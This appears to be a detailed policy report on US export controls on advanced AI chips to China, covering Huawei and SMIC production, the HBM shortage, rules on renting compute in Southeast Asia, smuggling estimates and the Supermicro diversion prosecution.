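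A Chinese chip designer can also avoid the country's shortage of advanced factories by ordering from one abroad. Huawei had been unable to use TSMC legally since 2020, but TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and these went to Huawei. Researchers found one of them inside a Huawei processor in October 2024. *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (Tom's Hardware) reports estimates that the dies were enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million Ascend 910C processors, which use two each.

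BIS responded in January 2025 with due-diligence rules for foundries. A foundry must now assume that a processor made on a 16-nanometre-class process or better exceeds the export thresholds, unless the chip meets certain conditions or BIS has approved its designer. For example, a chip is exempt from this assumption if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted company packages it. The transistor limit is higher for chips without HBM.

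The House committee argues that a designer could stay below the transistor limit and still produce a chip that exceeds the export thresholds. On a modern process this is plausible. Nvidia's A100, made on a 7-nanometre process, has 54 billion transistors and a TPP of 4,992. A 30-billion-transistor version with the same performance density of 6.0 would have a TPP of about 2,760, which is over the limit for data-centre chips. On older processes the problem is less serious. Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip made on a 12-nanometre process, has 21 billion transistors, a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, which passes every test. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese designers still working with TSMC use a 16-nanometre-class process. Feith warned of another loophole that would let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC or Samsung, but he was not sure it existed.

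### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gaps in controls on machines and servicing. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main provisions. The bill would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to China, whoever the buyer is. It would also name SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the foundry Hua Hong, and Huawei, and presume denial of licenses for machines, parts and servicing at all their factories and affiliates. An amendment removed a similar nationwide ban on cryogenic etching machines.

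The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, Washington would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The threat has a credible legal basis because ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. The controls would also be expensive for the Netherlands. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) puts the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion, and ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China (Heffernan, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*).

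The bill would also make the controls much more permanent because, as ChinaTalk points out, no president could loosen them alone. That would protect them from being traded away but make mistakes harder to correct. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill. It was still a proposal on 27 November 2026, and the Dutch government was resisting it, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* reported. The measure on chipmaking machines that Senator Scott agreed to attach to the defence bill is presumably the MATCH Act or a version of it.

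### What SMIC and Huawei can make

SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI expects the next one, N+4, to increase that density by only about 20%. Yield, the share of dies that work, is also a problem. The Institute for Progress cited reports of 5% to 20% yields for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. Heffernan reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at 26% in September 2026 and TSMC's at 90%.

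If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially as die area increases. In Epoch AI's example, a 137 mm² phone processor has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C would yield about 18%, and the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the 950, about 35%. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies when it began to rely on SMIC.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's process will provide little of that gain, so Huawei must put more silicon into each package. The controls are weaker for this step because they don't cover most machines for bonding dies together. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies on top of each other in its AI chips from 2030. This is much harder than in phones because larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate above, about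 half of two-die stacks of phone processors would work, but only about 1% of those made with 800 mm² dies would.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The Ascend 950 does about half as much eight-bit arithmetic as the H100. Tom's Hardware places one version of it between the H100 and the H200, but seems to be comparing Huawei's four-bit speed with Nvidia's eight-bit speed. Nvidia's B300, a current chip, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at four-bit arithmetic. Huawei is more competitive on memory bandwidth. If the HBM version of the 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

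Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking more chips together, and plans systems of 8,192 chips. Software remains a serious weakness. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### How much Huawei produces

To reach its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026, Epoch AI added up the memory available for each type:

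| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Their combined computing power is just under 4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. The least certain input is the amount of smuggled memory. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Its total for 2025, 800,000 Huawei chips, is easier to check and is close to the 812,000 that Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites from Chinese media. American officials had expected no more than about 200,000, perhaps because they underestimated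 Huawei's stock of TSMC dies.

The Institute for Progress gives a lower range for 2026, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 1% to 2% of American production. The low end is a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that expected manufacturing bottlenecks to reduce output, and the high end is a forecast by Bloomberg, which expected output to rise. Most such forecasts come from models of factory capacity. As of October 2025, no known teardown had found Chinese processor dies or HBM in a Huawei AI chip, so there was no physical proof that China could make these chips in volume by itself.

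Converted to H100s, the range is about 235,000 to 606,000, well below Epoch AI's 880,000. The 950PR may explain the difference, because the Institute for Progress wrote before Huawei began mass-producing it, and its forecasts covered the older Ascend 910 series. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's figure falls to about 500,000, which is inside the range. Both estimates put Huawei far behind Nvidia. McGuire also estimated Huawei's computing power for 2026 at about 4% of Nvidia's, using assumptions that favoured Huawei.

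### Is memory the limiting factor?

Epoch AI argues that a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's production more than SMIC's factories do. SMIC's wafer capacity seems to support this. Each Ascend 950 needs two 400 mm² processor dies, and a standard wafer has room for about 140. At a 26% yield, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take about 5,000 wafers a month, and even at a 5% yield they would take about 25,000. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other companies, but it should have enough wafers for the Ascend 950.

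China makes far less HBM. CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025. Huawei has relied on about 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese firms bought in late 2024, just before the American control took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or about 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that Huawei's production through 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, which would leave enough for only about 280,000 more 910Cs. If this is right, the stockpile will run out in 2026. Chinese firms had time to build the stockpile because the control came so late, and the stockpile has delayed the control's effect on production by about two years.

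Huawei's own choices are consistent with a shortage of HBM. It divided the 950 into two versions, and the 950PR, which came out first, has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. That makes it suitable for reading a user's question but slower at writing the answer. Its memory is probably not HBM in the usual sense, though Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* describes it as locally produced HBM. The bandwidth is low, and in a reported photograph the memory seems too far from the processor to be HBM. If it were HBM, China would be making far more of it than Epoch AI thinks. The 950PR also shows that Huawei can still make chips despite the shortage. About half of its expected output in 2026 needs no HBM, though those chips are less useful.

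Huawei's recent announcements are more optimistic. In September 2026 it said that the Ascend 960DT, a training chip, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to the Russian site ServerNews. An early launch would suggest that Huawei has some memory for the chip, but it could launch with only a small number of chips. Huawei also said that more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 systems were in operation. With up to 384 chips each, these systems could hold about 400,000 chips of the 910C generation, which Huawei could have built from the stockpile. Sales of the 950DT and 960DT in 2027 will be a better test of Huawei's memory supply, because it will need new memory for them.

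SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Nvidia's total computing power would therefore be about 200 times that of Huawei chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028. By 2028, processor speed would hold Huawei back nearly as much as memory, and its processor speed depends mainly on the lithography machines SMIC can get.

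## Third countries and rented computing power

A Chinese AI company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can still rent them in another country. It can send its data and software over a network to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, train the model there, and download the finished weights, so no chip enters China. ChinaTalk estimates that by November 2026 Chinese companies were renting large clusters equal to about 1.2 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce all year.

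### Why a ban on shipments did not cover renting

BIS used to advise that export law did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale).

The headquarters test of October 2023 covers chips exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS did not state whether a Malaysian data centre that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but renting was simpler and appeared to be legal.

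Southeast Asia was also convenient. It is a four-to-six-hour flight from Hong Kong, Shenzhen or Shanghai, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry said that AI servers were not controlled items under the country's Strategic Trade Act and that data centres could lease to anyone they chose, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Malaysia has approved about RM385.7 billion of investment in data centres and AI infrastructure since 2021, most of it around Kuala Lumpur and in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

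### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to deal with third countries in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country in the world and then made exceptions for countries and companies that Washington trusted. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out three groups:

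| Group | Members | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit, except for companies with headquarters in an embargoed country |
| Embargoed countries | China and others under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of denial, which also applied to their companies abroad |
| All others | Most of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil | A licence or an exception, within a national allocation |

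The default allocation for a country in the last group was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to Washington could get up to twice as much. Small orders did not need a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

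Large cloud companies could apply for trusted status. A "universal validated end user" from the United States or an allied country needed only one authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the default allocation for the whole country. "National" status was open to companies from any country not under embargo, but it covered only named locations up to a set size. The system favoured the biggest American cloud companies, which already had most of their chips in the United States.

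The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), it required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, about 17 times the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. BIS would by default refuse licences for every destination except 18 US allies. A special foreign direct product rule applied the same control to weights trained abroad on American chips. A Chinese company that trained such a model on rented American chips in Malaysia would therefore have needed a licence to bring the weights home.

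None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime BIS relied on guidance. In May 2025 it told exporters to look closely at data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 8,000 H100s. In May 2026 it issued guidance on buyers with Chinese headquarters, who need a licence wherever they take delivery of chips, though companies that only rent chips never take delivery.

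BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept two parts: an exception that lets companies ship chips abroad for manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public comments on it, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it gives, or will give, companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The limit is 12 million TPP.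 National Law Review calculated how much hardware it takes to exceed it:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import each year without a licence. But at peak speed, 758 H100s could still train the 100-billion-weight model described above in about 46 days, although in practice it would take considerably longer. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years on the same chips.

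The limit applies to the total access a data centre gives all companies covered by the rule, so an operator cannot rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers. BIS also counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only link is digital. A Chinese company could still rent small clusters from several unconnected operators. These would be adequate for experiments or running models, but much less useful for training a large model, which requires fast links between chips.

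Holland & Knight points out that a supplier also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. Taken literally, this rule could affect a Western developer that rents chips in Johor and sells its model to a business in Beijing.

Suppliers must now get information from a data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Asking about control as well as ownership makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent computing power through a spin-off in which it holds few shares.

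The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the rental as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn buyers about this requirement. The US government cannot easily seize servers in Malaysia, but it can deny an operator the next generation of chips, and a cloud company with ageing hardware will soon lose customers.

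Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The time is short, since Nvidia says its applications for China took more than half a year. BIS will review applications case by case and has published no criteria.

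BIS also now maintains that the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review treats this reading as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Nvidia seems to have had the same test in mind in early November, when it told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Meeting Nvidia's condition does not satisfy the new control, because an operator with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

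A separate part of the rule requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. BIS can add other countries to this list. Holland & Knight reports that the United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for deals between approved parties. BIS threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

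### Exemptions and data centres in the United States

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its own data centres in Malaysia without a licence. The exemption does not cover renting out computing power, so an American company, like any other, needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from a site abroad.

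The other exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The data centre must provide the computing power only for this purpose, the system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Chris McGuire warned that if BIS reads the exemption broadly, it could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The same chips can also train language models, and a licensing officer in Washington has no easy way to tell which use they are being put to. The exemption could matter a great deal in Johor, where DayOne, the company that runs the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

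The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent a thousand H100s in Johor can therefore rent them in Virginia without one. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. American authorities can inspect a site in Virginia and question its operator, but the rule does not require them to.

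BIS also used the rule to tighten due-diligence requirements for foundries and chip packagers. Some of them had been able to self-certify that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer did not need a licence, but the rule no longer allows this. This appears to be the loophole that Feith suspected. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Phone chips will probably get licences eventually, but BIS has been slow to process applications. The change also affects companies with no Chinese connection, such as designers in Israel, which cannot use one of the two forms of trusted status and must already have the other to avoid disruption.

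### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Estimates of the rented share have changed a lot in a few months. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access provided more than a third of China's compute. In November it put the share at about a fifth. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites a figure of about 24% from unidentified research. The difference between the last two figures is small and probably means little.

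ChinaTalk attributes the fall from a third to a fifth to a new model of Chinese compute. The lower share does not mean that Chinese companies were renting less. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI data, sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. If 1.2 million H100-equivalents are a fifth of the computing power China has access to, the total is about 6 million. They would be more than a third only if the total were below 3.6 million. The new model therefore presumably includes far more computing power inside China than the old one did.

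The rented share also depends on which chips are counted. A lab cannot train a leading model on chips scattered across many small data centres, and much of China's domestic hardware is in small clusters. When ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rises to about a third. This fraction is similar to the April estimate but measures something different. ChinaTalk describes its figures as illustrative.

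Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94% of the computing power at these sites is in three data centres in Johor, two belonging to DayOne and one to Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on Batam. This concentration should make enforcement easier, because BIS could reach most of the known capacity by dealing with three operators. However, Epoch AI can only count the sites it has found, and small or disguised rentals are the hardest to find.

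Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies cannot legally buy these chips, so the labs would have had to rent or smuggle them, but DePue's analysis does not show which they did.

Some Chinese companies wanted to own data centres abroad as well as rent space in them. Licensing records that Congress released in November show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

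### First effects in Southeast Asia

Within days of the rule, Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt went further than the rule, which allows shipments to American companies there without a licence and to other companies with one. Nvidia gave no date for resuming. According to Tom's Hardware, one cloud executive complained to the Financial Times that "no one knows how to apply for this license".

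Lenders also reacted, and Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance, is losing about $500 million in bank credit for the project. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian data-centre company, fell 10.4% on 26 November, while the main Malaysian index rose.

American AI companies could suffer too. Firmus Grid, a cloud company that Nvidia backs, is planning two data centres in Malaysia for OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta, according to Indian Defense News. The five-country exemption depends mainly on who receives the chips, so an operator from elsewhere may not qualify just because its tenant is American.

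Malaysia has chosen to cooperate. "We will comply," its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said in an interview reported in *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* (The Straits Times, 25 November). He said the trade ministry was in talks with Washington, and he expected little damage because Western companies run most of Malaysia's large data centres and use them mainly for themselves. The government has promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States has blacklisted. Customs officers are checking whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the centre of an American diversion investigation, illegally re-exported Nvidia servers.

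The effect on the Malaysian economy may be modest. The bank CIMB's worst case assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of current construction is postponed. Growth in 2027 would then be 0.19 percentage points lower, in an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. But data centres and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion, more than a third, of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so a long halt could reduce growth well beyond 2027.

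### Should Chinese companies be able to rent?

Renting out chips gives the United States more leverage than selling them does. A rented chip stays outside China and its owner can end the lease, but Washington cannot recall a chip that Nvidia has sold to a company in Shanghai. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern, even though the new rule did not yet exist.

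The operator of a data centre also knows how many chips each tenant uses, and it could give that information to a government. If Chinese companies turn to smuggled chips or Huawei's, outsiders will find their activity harder to track. In practice, rented chips have also been hard to track. Researchers have had to guess who the tenants in Johor are, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. The new customer checks should make tracking easier at operators that continue to serve Chinese companies under licence.

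Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad help pay for American chips, and their programmers continue to write software for Nvidia's platform. David Sacks's argument that exports weaken Huawei's incentive to catch up also applies to renting. SemiAnalysis had expected Chinese cloud companies to double their overseas leasing by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. The United States will have about 56 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026, so this is a useful but fairly small market for Nvidia.

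The case for closing the market rests mostly on training. Once a Chinese lab has trained a model on rented chips, it can copy the weights to China and keep them even if the lease is cancelled. Rented chips are also better than those China can make, and they come in the large clusters that training requires. ChinaTalk calculates that by the end of 2028, each 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's access to frontier-scale compute by a little over a month.

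The United States has more leverage over a company that rents chips to run its models than over one that rents them for training, because the first needs the chips every day and a cancelled lease interrupts its service at once. This is a reasonable argument for refusing large training clusters and licensing some inference. The rule applies the same limit to both, but BIS could treat them differently under case-by-case review. Under the rule, BIS will also consider on its merits an application to rent a Chinese company Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which is odd because it presumes denial if the same company wants to buy them.

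BIS may not have the legal power to enforce all of this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it had not become law by 18 November 2026. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that BIS thought it needed a new law, and an operator challenging the rule in court could argue the same. BIS would probably reply that it is controlling chips and what their owners do with them, which existing law allows. That argument looks stronger for chips sold after the rule took effect than for servers that had been in Johor for years.

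The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The AI OVERWATCH Act could instead settle part of the question if its final text includes the ban on remote access that Lau and colleagues describe.

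## Smuggling and enforcement

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that BIS never licensed for China. Typically, a company in a third country orders servers, supposedly for its own data centre, and brokers send them on to China. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers there advertise them fairly openly. But the people who smuggle them out of other countries have good reason to keep quiet, and nobody knows how many they move.

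### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the computing power in China at that time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of it.

Epoch AI starts with alleged diversion cases from indictments and newspaper investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases described below account for 89% of that. Because some of these chips may never have reached China, Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips arrived, and treats the reports in general as about 80% accurate. It then divides the adjusted total by the share of smuggling that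 it assumes comes to light. Its median for that share is 25%, with a lower limit of 10% and an upper limit of 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. Epoch AI estimated the share partly by analogy with research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, rather than measuring it.

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the detection rate. In a rough calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro servers, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the other cases reached China, these cases account for about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 150,000 after the discount for inaccurate reports. If the detection rate is 25%, total smuggling is about 610,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000. Epoch AI's own simulation of this method has a median of about 530,000.

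Epoch AI also estimated the trade from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raises the total to include the smuggled chips, about 18% by its estimate, that reach users without passing through a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. This method can count chips that no investigator has traced, but dealers may exaggerate their sales, and chips sold from one dealer to another may be counted twice.

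The final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the documented cases. Averaging raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails. It also produces a narrower range than either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods make largely independent errors. Some cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch AI's range.

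Two earlier estimates are fairly close:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first of these estimates at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS. Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation.

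### Trade and procurement records

Customs data can provide a more independent check. If China reports importing many more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia reports exporting to China, smuggling is one possible cause, because exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to hide the servers from customs, while importers in China have little.

But the records don't show which chips were in the servers, and legal trade can produce a gap too. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Shipments into Malaysia are just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, so many of those machines probably stayed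 there. The US government was suspicious enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported that month.

*Covert Compute* (2026), a study of individual transactions by Mishel Kondi of the Washington research group C4ADS, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The study also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

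These sums are less than 1% of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, and most contracts and customs forms don't name them, so the study can't show how large the trade is. It is better evidence about who uses the chips, which indictments often don't specify.

### From exporter checks to the Entity List

The seller makes the first check and must screen the buyer against American lists and look into warning signs, such as a new company placing a very large order. Some suppliers also visit the customer. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled.

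BIS officials can also visit the buyer, though a visit confirms only that the equipment was there on that day. They made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before the agency decided on a licence, and the rest followed shipment. About 25 officers stationed abroad carried out 88% of the checks, or around 65 each, and these covered every kind of controlled product.

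If BIS suspects a violation, it can hold the goods, fine the company, bar it from exporting or refer the case to the Justice Department. The table shows how often it took some of these steps in fiscal 2025, again for all controlled goods.

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Detentions of goods | 705 |
| Seizures | 232 |
| Orders denying export privileges | 29 |
| Completed administrative cases | 53 |
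| Criminal convictions | 65 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 142 |

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly broke the law. This is hard to prove when several companies in different countries have handled the goods. To add a company to the Entity List, BIS only has to conclude that it poses a risk to national security or foreign policy. Listing is therefore faster, but it does not punish anyone for past shipments.

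Penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Much of the rise came from a few cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. BIS imposed over $258 million in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, and a $252 million settlement with the chipmaking-equipment supplier Applied Materials seems to account for nearly all of it.

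BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. He wanted to raise enforcement spending from $122 million to $301 million. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would pay for 290 more agents and increase officers abroad from 25 to over 65.

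The same article notes that the request does nothing for licensing or guidance. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes BIS as concentrating on enforcement and engaging less with industry. This could weaken the controls, because exporters make many more checks than BIS does and need to know what to look for.

### The Supermicro prosecution

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment charging three men connected to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers to China in violation of export controls (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Wally Liaw had co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed sales at its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside contractor.

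Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The only figure prosecutors give for servers sent to China is at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors also say the defendants used false records and thousands of non-working servers to deceive Supermicro's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector.

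Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to obstructing justice and to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena.

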